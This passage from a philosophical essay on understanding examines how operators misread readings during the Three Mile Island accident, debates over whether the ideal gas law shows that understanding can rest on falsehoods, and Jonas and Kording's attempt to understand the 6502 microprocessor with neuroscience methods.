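The valve stayed open until 6:22. In the first 100 minutes the circuit lost some 32,000 gallons through the valve and the drain, more than a third of what it held. Several other signs reached the control room in that time.

| Sign | What the crew made of it | The dependence that would have explained it |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe beyond the relief valve reached 285 °F (about 140 °C) | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The pipe had run hot before the accident too, because a valve was leaking slightly | A pipe cools once the flow stops, so a reading that stays high needs a continuing supply of steam |
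| Water collected in the bottom of the reactor building | They had the pumps that removed it turned off, without tracing where it came from | Water on the floor has to have left some pipe or tank |
| Neutron detectors outside the core gave rising readings | The chain reaction might be starting again | Water between core and detector stops neutrons, so less water lets more of them through |
| The pumps circulating the coolant shook violently | The shaking might wreck the pumps | A pump shakes when it takes in steam along with water |

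The first reading shows how a familiar fault can hide a new one. Under a written procedure, 200 °F in that pipe indicated an open relief valve, but the crew had seen readings around that figure when nothing much was wrong. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, expected the pipe to be hot for a while because he knew the valve had opened. His explanation was plausible for the first few minutes but became less so as time passed.

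After the cut in emergency cooling, the crew's most damaging decision was to turn off the shaking pumps. They stopped two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, to save them from damage. Until then, the mixture of water and steam that the pumps pushed through the core had still carried off heat. Once the pumps stopped, the steam rose, the water settled, and the top of the core was soon dry. By about six o'clock, some of the metal tubes around the fuel had burst. At high temperatures this metal reacts with steam, producing hydrogen and more heat.

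At 6:22, after a supervisor for the next shift came in and looked at the readings, the crew closed a second valve in line with the relief valve, and the leak stopped. They did not turn the emergency cooling back up for almost another hour, and they did not get a coolant pump running steadily again until 7:50 that evening. About half the core had melted, but nobody knew this until engineers examined the inside of the vessel years later.

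### What the Commission said about training

The Commission called the training "greatly deficient". It said the operators might have learned enough to run the plant under normal conditions, but found that "the depth of understanding, even of senior reactor operators, left them unprepared" for events as confusing as the accident. It judged the equipment good enough that, without human failures, the accident "would have been a minor incident".

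Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, trained operators on a simulator that could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, so the crew had never practised with the combination of readings that mattered most. The training programme met the NRC's standards, and candidates from Three Mile Island had scored above the national average in the licensing examination. But a candidate at any plant could fail the part on emergency procedures and still pass on his average mark. Like the geometry student before his teacher changed the questions, the operators had done well on the questions that examiners usually asked.

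### The case for the operators

Much of this was not the crew's fault. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, the operators had no way to silence the trivial ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. The Commission found the relevant procedures so confusing that operators could read them as instructions to do what the crew did. The American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident* names inadequate instruments and inadequate emergency training as root causes of the operators' failure to respond properly. GAO, which audits for Congress, reviewed eight investigations of the accident. Its report, *Three Mile Island* (1980), says that most investigators blamed a combination of faulty equipment, training, design and procedures, and that the NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time.

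In September 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators there cut the emergency cooling too. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of its power, they closed off the leak after about twenty minutes, and the core was not damaged. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, realized that the core might have been damaged at full power. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island he wrote a memorandum urging the company to give operators clear instructions not to cut the cooling so early, but it issued none before the accident.

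People with far more theoretical training also misread the accident. Managers and company engineers joined the crew by telephone or in person during the morning, but restoring proper cooling still took most of the day. Over the following weekend, NRC staff feared that hydrogen in the reactor vessel would explode. They had overlooked that hydrogen dissolved in the water recombines with the oxygen that radiation releases, so oxygen could not build up.

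The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on cases like this in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in systems whose parts interact in many hidden ways and leave little time to intervene, small failures will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody on the spot can understand. Investigators then pick out the few signals that mattered, which is easy once they know what happened, and attribute the accident to operator error.

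### Understanding, information or design

Asking what would have prevented the accident doesn't settle the question, because either a better design or better understanding would have. The crew could have stopped the leak within minutes, however little they understood, if the panel light had shown the valve's real position. They would also have left the emergency pumps running, whatever the light showed, if they had understood how the water level could mislead them. Although a better design would have been enough, that doesn't show the crew understood the plant, because the design would have made the understanding they lacked unnecessary.

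What people did once they had the missing information is better evidence, because the misleading light doesn't explain it. After closing off the leaking valve at 6:22, the crew left the circuit short of water for the better part of an hour. The Commission could not explain this delay. The most likely reason is that the crew still took a high level in the pressurizer to mean a full circuit. Later that morning, technicians measured temperatures directly above the core by hand, because the plant's computer printed only question marks for anything above 700 °F. Some readings were above 2,000 °F. Others were absurdly low, and the technicians' supervisor decided that none could be trusted. He could have acted on the readings, but they didn't fit what he believed about the core. Elgin's remark that a connected set of commitments can make a mistake harder to correct applies here, since doubting the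 thermometers was easier than giving up everything he believed because he thought the vessel was full.

The crew at another plant, Davis-Besse, drew the same wrong conclusion from the same pair of readings, so the cause can't have been peculiar to the four men at Three Mile Island or their control room. The Commission found that the lack of understanding behind the operators' mistakes also existed at the NRC, the utility and its suppliers.

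Perrow's objection is still a good argument against blaming the operators. Someone can fail to understand a plant because nobody gave him a fair chance to, and a breakdown at four in the morning is a poor test of understanding. It combines an unfamiliar problem with noise, haste and bad instruments, and a person may be unable to use what he would have worked out calmly at a desk, as happened to Lawson with her diving weights. Haste could easily explain Frederick's first decision, but it explains the next two hours less well. In that time the crew was able to consider the hot pipe, the wet floor and the shaking pumps, and found a separate reason for each, although one open valve would have explained them all. Dunn's memorandum shows that the accident could be understood, although he had a completed record of a similar event and no alarms ringing.

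It seems that bad design and bad information started the accident, and that the crew's lack of understanding kept it going. They understood a good deal about the plant, but not when they could rely on their most useful gauge.

### Training after the accident

The Commission asked for continuing training with an emphasis on diagnosing complicated breakdowns and on "the fundamental understanding of reactor safety". Some of the changes that followed were aimed at that understanding. From 1980 the NRC required operators to study heat transfer, fluid flow and thermodynamics, the subjects that explain why water boils when the pressure drops. It tested them on these subjects, and they could no longer pass on a good average if they failed one part. Utilities also had to put a shift technical advisor on duty, someone with an engineering education who could step back from the controls and work out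 what was happening. Simulators came to match individual plants and to reproduce more kinds of accident. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the NRC describes as the industry's own policing group.

Other changes made understanding less necessary. The final report of the NRC's task force on the accident set separate goals for training and for emergency procedures. The old procedures were written for particular events, such as a broken pipe, so an operator had to diagnose the event before he could choose the right one. The new procedures started from symptoms. If the water comes too close to boiling, the operator restores emergency cooling, whatever the cause and however high the pressurizer level. New instruments displayed the margin to boiling, the true position of the relief valve and signs of the water level in the vessel. With these procedures and instruments,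 an operator could have saved the core at Three Mile Island without knowing why the pressurizer level had risen. The engineers who wrote the procedure did need to know why, as Dunn did when he proposed much the same rule in 1978.

Nobody can say how much each kind of change contributed, because the industry made them all at about the same time. When the NRC assessed the upgrading of operators' training and qualifications, it relied on estimates from a panel of experts. The panel judged that about 15 per cent of reactor licensees already had good training and capable staff and would gain little. It still expected a significant reduction in human error overall, because many of the other licensees had much room to improve.

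## The ideal gas law

The operators at Three Mile Island got into trouble because they did not realize that the water level in the pressurizer had stopped being a reliable guide. Scientists also rely on descriptions that hold only within limits, and they often know that the underlying assumptions are never true. The example philosophers discuss most is the ideal gas law, which no real gas obeys exactly. They disagree about whether it shows that understanding is not factive, meaning that false claims can be part of it. Knowledge is factive, since nobody can know that a valve is shut when it is open. If a person can understand a gas through the ideal gas law, understanding differs from knowledge in this respect too.

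### One mole of carbon dioxide

The law relates quantities that people can measure without thinking about molecules:

PV = nRT

In the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of it in moles, and T its temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. R is a constant, about 0.0821 for litres and atmospheres. Chemists built the law from separate observations, such as Robert Boyle's that the pressure of a gas doubles when its volume halves. The law also follows from a simple model of molecules, and *Veritism refuted?* (Nawar, 2019) sketches the derivation.

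A molecule of mass m bounces back and forth at speed u between two walls of a cubical box with sides of length L. Each time it rebounds from a wall, its momentum changes by 2mu, and it returns to the same wall after 2L/u. Its average force on the wall is therefore 2mu divided by 2L/u, which is mu²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives a pressure of mu²/V. For N molecules, PV is N times the average of mu². That average is proportional to the temperature, so PV = nRT.

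Several assumptions in this derivation are false. It assumes that the molecule is a point, so that it can travel the full length of the box, that no other molecule attracts or repels it, so that its speed stays constant on the way, and that it loses no energy at the wall. A real molecule of carbon dioxide has three atoms in a row, takes up space and attracts its neighbours. Doyle, Egan and colleagues add in *Non-Factive Understanding* that the assumptions are inconsistent with one another, because without some interaction between its particles, a gas would never settle into the equilibrium in which it has a definite pressure and temperature. They also point out that the false assumptions are part of the derivation and not of the law, which does not mention molecules.

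Johannes van der Waals put the two main omissions back in 1873:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

For one mole, the pressure is RT/(V − b) − a/V². The constant b is the volume that the molecules make unavailable to one another, and a measures the strength of their attraction, which pulls molecules back as they approach the wall. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.0427 and a is about 3.59, again in litres and atmospheres.

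| One mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K | In 24.6 litres | In 1 litre |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure by the ideal gas law | 1.001 atm | 24.6 atm |
| Pressure after allowing for the molecules' size | 1.002 atm | 25.7 atm |
| Reduction due to attraction | 0.006 atm | 3.6 atm |
| Pressure by van der Waals's equation | 0.996 atm | 22.1 atm |
| Excess of the ideal figure | 0.4% | 11% |

The larger vessel is at ordinary atmospheric pressure. The molecules there exclude one another from less than 0.2% of the space, and are mostly too far apart for their attraction to matter. In one litre, the ideal gas law is wrong by about 10%. These percentages are rough because van der Waals's equation is also an approximation. If the gas is compressed further at 300 K, it starts to liquefy before the pressure reaches 70 atmospheres. An ideal gas never liquefies, because its molecules don't attract one another.

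### A paint sample

Elgin knows all this and still thinks that people understand gases by means of the ideal gas. It is her standard example of a felicitous falsehood. She denies that such falsehoods are stopgaps. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, notes that physicists have had more accurate equations for a long time. The most accurate is the virial equation, which for a fixed amount of gas is

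PV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

The virial coefficient B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions among three, and so on. Scientists can make the result as precise as they like by adding terms, but they have kept the ideal gas law.

Elgin explains how a false description can help by comparing it to a paint sample. A jonquil yellow sample card both has that colour and refers to it, a combination Elgin calls exemplification. The card is also small and rectangular, but it doesn't exemplify those features, and customers who know how to use it ignore them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sample can give customers access to a shade even if its own colour is slightly different. The ideal gas law likewise exemplifies the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, and leaves out everything else about a gas.

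Elgin thinks people can also learn from what such a model omits. If a calculation that ignores attraction between molecules gives the right pressure, they have reason to think attraction is negligible at the precision they need. She borrows another example, a dripping tap, from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. To describe the moment before a drop breaks off, physicists treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity, and their result explains why drops of different liquids have the same shape at that point. Someone who solved the full equations for one tap would get the shape, but would not see that gravity made no difference to it or that the result held for other liquids.

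A false description can therefore be better than a more accurate one, and not only because people have a limited ability to calculate. Elgin compares models to microscopes, which let everybody see more, rather than to spectacles, which correct a defect. She concludes that an epistemology that admits only truths cannot account for what science achieves.

An accurate result from the ideal gas law does not by itself show that the factors it leaves out are negligible. Suppose someone heats one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container to 1,000 K. The ideal gas law gives a pressure of 82.06 atmospheres and van der Waals's equation gives 82.12, a difference of less than a tenth of one per cent. Yet attraction between the molecules lowers the pressure by 3.6 atmospheres, and the space they take up raises it by almost exactly as much. Someone who relied on the agreement between the two results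 would wrongly conclude that the molecules hardly affect one another. To find the mistake, she would have to change the temperature or correct for one effect at a time.

### The truths behind an idealization

Strevens accepts that idealizations help people understand, but he thinks that understanding consists of grasping truths. In his view, an idealization marks a factor that makes no difference to what someone wants to explain. A physicist who sets the attraction between molecules to zero indicates that its real value doesn't help explain why the gas obeys Boyle's law. She understands which factors make a difference and which do not, and she is right about both.

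This depends on what she wants to explain. *Idealisations in Economics*, which borrows from Strevens to defend simplified economic models, distinguishes explaining a quantity's exact value from explaining why it is roughly that value. Attraction helps explain why the pressure in the large vessel is 0.996 atmospheres rather than 1.001, but not why it is about one atmosphere rather than two.

The heated litre is a harder case for Strevens, because attraction and size each change the pressure by about 4 per cent. He could perhaps answer that the two together make no difference. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* raises the more general difficulty that some models distort their subject as a whole, so nobody can separate an accurate part about the difference-makers from a harmless false part. It appeals instead to universality, the fact that physically different systems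 can behave alike on a large scale. Helium and carbon dioxide have very different molecules, but at atmospheric pressure and room temperature both follow the ideal gas law to within half a per cent.

Nawar defends truth in another way, by replacing each false statement with a true one. A person can accept that PV = nRT is approximately true instead of accepting it outright. She can also accept, as chemistry textbooks often put it, that gases come closer to obeying the law as their pressure approaches zero. The claim that molecules have no size is not even nearly true, but she can replace it with the claim that their size doesn't matter under certain conditions. If a student believes that the law is exactly true and then learns that it is only approximate, she surely understands gases better, and what she has learned is a truth. Nawar concludes that there is always some truth with more epistemic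 value than the idealization taken at face value. *The truth about better understanding?* likewise argues that a strictly factive theory can answer Elgin.

Elgin had already objected that such qualifications mislead. Saying that a law holds at low pressures suggests that it is useless at higher ones, and writing out the virial equation suggests that all its terms matter. Nawar replies that a speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding a sentence. In any case, what a remark suggests to a listener has no bearing on what the speaker has grasped. Elgin answers that leaving out irrelevant details is a good rule for conversation because it is first a good rule for understanding. That may be so, but a person can know that a term exists and still ignore it.

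In a critical review of Catherine Z. Elgin's *True Enough* in *Mind*, Bengson (2020) argues that Elgin's own theory mishandles the contributions that false claims make to science and makes a range of simple comparisons of understanding impossible. The example of Nawar's student suggests why comparisons might be a problem. She uses the same false equation before and after the lesson, so the equation cannot be what makes her later understanding better. Elgin can answer that the student fell short at first, because her theory requires people to be aware whether they accept a claim as true or as a felicitous falsehood. But a requirement to be right about which of one's claims are false is a requirement of truth, and Elgin's theory seems to need it.

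### Falsehoods as premises

Elgin's main reply to Nawar is that his replacements for the law may deserve belief but cannot serve as premises in its place. She grants that "approximately" is sometimes good enough, but calls the other replacements "non-starters". She has a point, since we cannot infer anything about the pressure in a vessel from the statement that PV = nRT is a useful idealization.

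The claim that the ideal gas law holds approximately is also too weak to answer some simple questions. Suppose a tube with a sliding plug in it connects a litre of carbon dioxide to a litre of helium, with one mole of each gas at 300 K. It is true that the two pressures are approximately equal, but this does not settle which way the plug will move. The ideal gas law implies that they are exactly equal and that the plug will stay where it is, which is wrong. By van der Waals's equation, the helium is at about 25.2 atmospheres and the carbon dioxide at 22.1, so the plug moves towards the carbon dioxide.

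A premise needs a number to be both true and useful. In the 24.6-litre example, if the molecules had no size and did not attract one another, the pressure would be 1.001 atmospheres. The real pressure is within half a per cent of that, so it is between about 0.996 and 1.006 atmospheres. Both premises are true, because the false assumptions appear only after an "if", and the two premises together are enough for the conclusion.

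Elgin concedes that she has not proved that the falsehoods cannot be eliminated. She says that nobody knows how to eliminate them yet and that scientists show no wish to. She also cites Paul Teller, who argues that no real sample of air has one exact temperature or composition, so any statement of the speed of sound in it is already an idealization. The same is true of the 300 K in these examples. But a range solves this problem too, because it can be true that every part of the gas is between 299 and 301 K.

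Doyle and colleagues argue more carefully for Elgin's side. They grant that a false claim can give some understanding and still be only a step toward a truer one. Copernicus understood something about the planets although he took their orbits to be circles, but Kepler's more accurate account gave a better understanding. They think that showing understanding is not factive requires a falsehood that a more accurate claim would not improve on. An opponent might derive the ideal gas law from the virial equation, whose correction terms shrink as the volume grows, and so avoid assuming that molecules don't interact. They reply that the corrections vanish only if the vessel and the number of molecules become infinite, which is another falsehood. This is right about the exact law, but the law can still give the pressure to within half a per cent in a finite vessel.

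Their best example is liquid helium. Physicists can model it as a quantum gas whose atoms do not interact, which is not even approximately true of a liquid. The model predicts a change of state at 3.3 K. Helium does change, into a liquid that flows without friction, but at 2.17 K. The predicted temperature is about 50 per cent too high, so the model cannot be justified on the grounds that its error is small. It still correctly predicts that a change occurs, so a person who asked only whether helium changes state would get a true answer.

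Everyday explanations do not work like this, since nobody would accept both that faulty wiring burned down a house and that the wiring was sound. Doyle and colleagues suggest that scientists may use the word "explain" differently. A simpler possibility is that scientists reason about what would happen if the assumptions were true, and rely separately on the claim that the real system differs too little to matter. Doyle and colleagues allow that the false assumptions may be valuable only as a means to true beliefs. Nawar adds that people who put truth first can also accept a falsehood in Elgin's sense, by using it without believing it.

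So Elgin's reply works against the wording of Nawar's replacements, but not against the idea behind them. She is right, though, that the falsehood contributes to understanding. A student who knew only that gases depart slightly from the ideal at low pressure could not calculate anything, and one who knew only the picture of molecules as bouncing points would confidently give the wrong pressure for one litre. Understanding the gas takes both the picture, which may be false, and a correct sense of its limits.

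### Potochnik's middle position

Potochnik is closer to Elgin than to Nawar, but gives accuracy a larger role than Elgin does. In *Abandoning Veritism*, she distinguishes an idealization, such as the assumption that molecules are points, from the idealized representation it makes possible, such as the gas law. In her view, the law should be approximately true of the gases it explains, but the assumption can be far from true. Its falsity helps because it leaves out details that would hide the pattern in the gases' behaviour. She admits that one can preserve a truth requirement, for instance by saying that the law is true of this pattern, but thinks that doing so obscures why scientists keep idealized explanations when more accurate ones are available.

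How far she disagrees with Strevens is unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that she wants to explain the concrete behaviour of a gas in a container, while he wants to explain a more abstract fact, such as that the gas expanded. If they were explaining the same thing, they might largely agree.

In her review, *Catherine Z. Elgin, True Enough*, Potochnik objects to Elgin's requirement that a person's commitments about a topic be consistent with one another. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules do not attract one another, van der Waals's equation assumes that they do, and chemists use both for the same gas. Elgin accepts that joining two felicitous falsehoods may not produce a felicitous one. Elgin could reply that a chemist accepts each assumption only within limits and never combines them, but then the limits, rather than the assumptions, would again have to be right.

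Potochnik prefers a standard of accuracy that varies with what a claim is used for. Her example is the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for the rise and fall of predators and prey. It assumes that predators have limitless appetites, which is false of every animal but doesn't make the model less useful. It also assumes that prey would multiply exponentially without predators, and the model is of little use for populations where that isn't roughly true.

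### How to tell when the law no longer holds

A false description still has to capture how a quantity depends on what the user intends to change, as precisely as she needs. De Regt remarks in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that "true enough" makes sense only with a particular purpose in mind. The same mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K can illustrate this.

| Question | Is the ideal gas law good enough? |
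|---|---|
| What will the pressure be if the 24.6 litres shrink to half? | Yes, to within one per cent |
| Will a one-litre bottle built for 50 atmospheres hold the gas? | Yes. The law overstates the pressure, so the error is on the safe side |
| A gauge on a one-litre bottle shows 22.1 atmospheres. How much gas is inside? | Only roughly. The law gives 0.9 moles, and there is one |
| At what pressure will the gas turn into liquid? | No, because attraction, which the law omits, is what makes it condense |

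The ideal gas law should be stated together with its limits. Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, goes further and includes such conditions in the content of an idealized claim, so that its idealizations do not make it false. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, by van der Waals's equation, the pressure calculated from the ideal gas law is too high by a fraction of roughly 0.1 divided by the number of litres per mole. A user who can tolerate an error of one per cent therefore needs at least about ten litres per mole, which means a pressure below about two and a half atmospheres. She has to recalculate this limit for any other temperature.

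In general, she can check an idealization by putting the omitted factor back and seeing whether the answer changes by more than she can tolerate. She should do this for each factor separately and under several conditions, or a coincidence like the one at 1,000 K may mislead her. People who defend a simple model of a complicated computer program as an idealization should do the same kind of check for their users.

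A user without a better equation can look for combinations of readings that the description rules out. At a constant temperature, the pressure of an ideal gas times its volume stays the same. In the carbon dioxide, this product falls from 24.5 at the larger volume to 22.1 at the smaller, so anyone with a pressure gauge and a known volume can tell that something is wrong without knowing what. The crew at Three Mile Island had a sign of this kind within minutes, when the pressure fell while the water level rose.

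## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods of brain research to an almost complete record of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Many neuroscientists believe that they mainly lack data, and that they will understand the brain once they have enough. This belief is hard to check on the brain because nobody knows the right answer, but engineers designed the 6502 and know how it works.

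A team called Visual6502 had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The resulting simulator runs the original games and outputs the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were behaviours of an animal. They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing.

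### What an engineer would say

The processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, with a clock signal timing the steps. The instruction might be to add the contents of two registers, small stores that each hold one byte, or eight binary digits. The decoder then switches on the arithmetic unit, which adds the two numbers and stores the result. The next instruction may write that result to memory.

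The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is built from adders for single digits. These are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. The output of a NAND gate, for instance, is off only when both its inputs are on. An engineer can move between these levels and, at each one, ignore most of what lies below. She even treats every wire as either on or off, although voltages vary continuously. Elgin could count this as another felicitous falsehood.

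### Removing one transistor at a time

Neurologists have long inferred what a part of the brain does from what patients cannot do after damage to it. Jonas and Kording applied the same method to the chip's transistors. They forced each one in turn to stay on, then checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
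| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

A transistor does some small job in a gate or an adder, and does the same job whatever program is running. For this reason, Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of the 186 transistors in the third row are Donkey Kong transistors, as some brain areas are thought to be face areas.

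Suppose a transistor helps carry a digit in addition. In binary, 7 plus 1 is 0111 plus 0001, and the chip must carry a 1 three times to get the right answer, 1000. If damage to the transistor blocks the last carry, the chip gets 0. It still adds 4 and 1 correctly, because that sum has nothing to carry. If only Donkey Kong needs this carry before its first frame, then it is true that the transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong. But that result depends on which three programs Jonas and Kording ran and when they stopped looking. It doesn't show whether a fourth game would start, or whether Space Invaders would go wrong a minute later. Someone who knows that the transistor handles a carry can work out both from the programs, and can also explain why Donkey Kong fails.

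The lesion findings are a problem for any simple version of the view that understanding means grasping dependence relations. Jonas and Kording established such relations by intervening on the chip, which is better evidence than a correlation. Anyone who memorised them could answer 10,530 what-if questions, one for each combination of transistor and game. But each answer links a single transistor directly to a whole game. The child whose house burned down had a map like this, with a single arrow from the wiring to the fire. Even ten thousand such arrows would not add up to her father's map, which includes the steps in between.

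Damaging larger pieces would help somewhat. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier thought experiment, describes a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that the ones that don't display a proper picture all have damaged video cards. This is closer to what an engineer would say, since a video card is a real working unit, and it would be useful to a repairer. But it doesn't explain how the card makes a picture.

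### Tuning, rhythms and hidden signals

Physiologists often describe a nerve cell by what makes it fire. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a firing, and compared every transistor's firing rate during Space Invaders with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. A researcher who found such a cell in a visual area of the brain might take it for a brightness detector. Yet none of the five example transistors has anything directly to do with brightness, and a separate graphics chip produces the picture. Jonas and Kording suspect that the correlation arises because the game passes through stages, and both the picture and the processor's work differ from one stage to the next.

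Electrodes and brain scanners often pick up the combined activity of many cells, so Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching over patches of the chip. The averages looked much like brain recordings, and different regions had different rhythms. Some neuroscientists treat such rhythms as clues to how brain regions compute and communicate. In the chip they are by-products, and the rhythm an engineer would mention is the clock. Jonas and Kording then tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. The results correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. While the chip ran Pitfall, however, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

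Dimension reduction gave the most promising result. It replaces a mass of signals with a few that approximate them. If xᵢ(t) is the activity of transistor i at time t, Jonas and Kording looked for six signals h₁ to h₆ such that

xᵢ(t) ≈ wᵢ₁h₁(t) + wᵢ₂h₂(t) + … + wᵢ₆h₆(t)

where none of the weights w or signals h is negative. They settled on six because that number gave the most interpretable result. One of the six closely followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

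An engineer would also name these three signals, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the six curves with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Without those known signals, they would have had six regular curves and no reason to call one of them a clock. Someone who has learned that the chip alternates between reading and writing still doesn't know that some of the values it reads are instructions.

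### What the complete record did not supply

Jonas and Kording had a full wiring diagram, a record of everything the transistors did during the run, and thousands of true causal findings. None of this supplied the framework an engineer uses to organize such facts, which includes the concepts of a register and an instruction and lets her judge which differences between transistors she can ignore. An algorithm that sorted some of the chip's transistors by their connections perhaps came closest. One of its groups contained transistors that store data, and another contained those that connect three registers to a shared set of wires. But only someone who already knew about registers could say what the groups were.

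The simulator raises a difficulty for Elgin. Anyone who can run it can find out what would happen if any transistor failed, much as Lipton's student can with the planets of her orrery. Elgin credits the student with understanding, but it would be odd to say the same of everyone with a copy of the simulator. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) reports the argument that simulating every component is not enough, since people can do this with artificial neural networks, and know every weight, but still not understand them. One difference is that each ball in the orrery stands for something the student wants to ask about, whereas someone using the simulator to learn why a score has dropped from 7 to 0 has no idea which of 3,510 transistors to change. Asking either person to predict the result before using the model would be a fairer test.

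*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) inspired the experiment. Lazebnik studied how cells destroy themselves, a subject on which about 10,000 papers were appearing every year. A colleague had warned him that people in such fields can learn more and more facts while understanding less. He remembered a teacher's advice to test a method on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to fix a broken radio with about a hundred components.

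They buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops when he removes a certain wire. The wire connects a long, extendable metal object to the rest of the radio, and he names this object the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that the radio will play without this object but needs a different one, made of graphite, which she names the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. All these findings are true. An engineer would presumably say that the radio has two aerials for different wavebands and a switch to choose between them.

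The biologists can sometimes repair the radio. If a part has burned out, they will see that it is black where the same part in a working radio is red. But they will probably fail if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because neither the look of the parts nor their connections will show it. Lazebnik thinks that the engineer succeeds because of her language. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the capacity of a capacitor instead of its colour, so she can calculate with it, and can recognise an amplifier in a device she has never seen. Words such as "amplifier" and "register" classify parts by what they do in a circuit. Whoever applies them correctly can already infer something about how the part will behave, which nobody can do from "round, brightly coloured, two legs". (Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost the diagram.)

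### Was the test fair?

The main published reply is that Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) say that even a complete record of a person playing a whole game would have taught Jonas and Kording nothing important, because they had no "conceptual structure in place" to pick out the patterns that matter. An engineer who wanted to copy the console would first study how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, before asking how the chip produces this behavior.

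Krakauer and colleagues give the example of the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark because the sound reaches one ear slightly before the other. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to compute the direction from this difference. Signals from the two ears travel along delay lines towards a row of detectors, each of which responds only when both signals arrive together, so the position of the active detector gives the direction of the sound. Physiologists who knew what to look for later found much of this arrangement in the owl. Without Jeffress's proposal, they would probably not have recognised it in a pile of recordings.

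This reply explains the failure and supports the lesson, since on this view the framework has to come from somewhere other than the data. Jonas and Kording agree that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors have them. But the engineer's starting point might not take her as far as Krakauer and colleagues suppose. From the game she could infer that something must store the score and add to it. The cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions, however, is the same in every program, and no game shows it on the screen.

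Others object that a chip is unlike a brain. Jonas and Kording accept this but think that most of the differences should have made their task easier, because the chip is small, has one kind of transistor and never behaves randomly. But nearly half of the transistors were indispensable to all three games, whereas most animals can lose a single nerve cell without harm, so the methods may suit brains better than chips. The brain may also lack the kind of structure that the methods failed to find. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise a brain as it does a processor, and *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) cites the psychologist Robert Epstein, who denies that the brain processes information at all. These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about neuroscience from one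 chip, but a single example is enough to show that complete data about a system need not lead to understanding it.

Richer experiments might well have succeeded. Jonas and Kording suggest making the processor do the same arithmetic operation at every step, so that damaging the chip would reveal which parts are involved in it. To write such a program, a researcher must already know that the chip follows instructions and that one of them means "add". She could perhaps find this out by feeding the chip arbitrary bytes, guessing what each does and correcting her guesses. So the study shows only that these analyses of these recordings did not supply the framework, not that no experiment could.

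Even that is the judgement of two people who understood the chip before they began. They did not give their results to someone who did not know what a register was and ask her to predict anything, as Kieras did with his control panel. Their judgement about the 6502 is probably right, since none of the results mentions anything like an instruction. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) says that neuroscientists rarely discuss their goals, and expresses the hope that testing their tools will lead to a more explicit definition of understanding.

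### Being able to make one

The engineers who designed the 6502 could also make another. Dretske (2000), in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, treats something like this ability as a condition of understanding, though he admits his title is not literally true. A person may understand a thing but be unable to make it because she is clumsy or poor, or because making it is illegal. Making a thing is not enough for understanding either. Dretske's son once assembled a television set from a kit by following the manual, but this gave him no idea how television worked.

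Dretske requires a person to know how to put the thing together, whether or not she can do it. In a longer extract in the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course notes *Robot Intentionality III*, he adds that the recipe must start from parts she already understands, and that no part may already have the capacity she wants to explain. For example, nobody learns what cake is from a recipe for making a big cake out of small ones. The engineer's account of the adder passes this test, because no single transistor can add.

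But the Visual6502 team's list of connections would also let a factory build a working chip, transistor by transistor, even if nobody there knew what a register was. Dretske can accept this, since he claims only that being able to make a thing is necessary for understanding it. His claim is stronger if "make" means design rather than copy. Jonas and Kording point out that many electrical engineering students know several ways to build a circuit that does the same job. Such a student could replace the adder with a different one and expect the games to run. The factory could not safely change anything, because nobody there would know which features of the layout matter.

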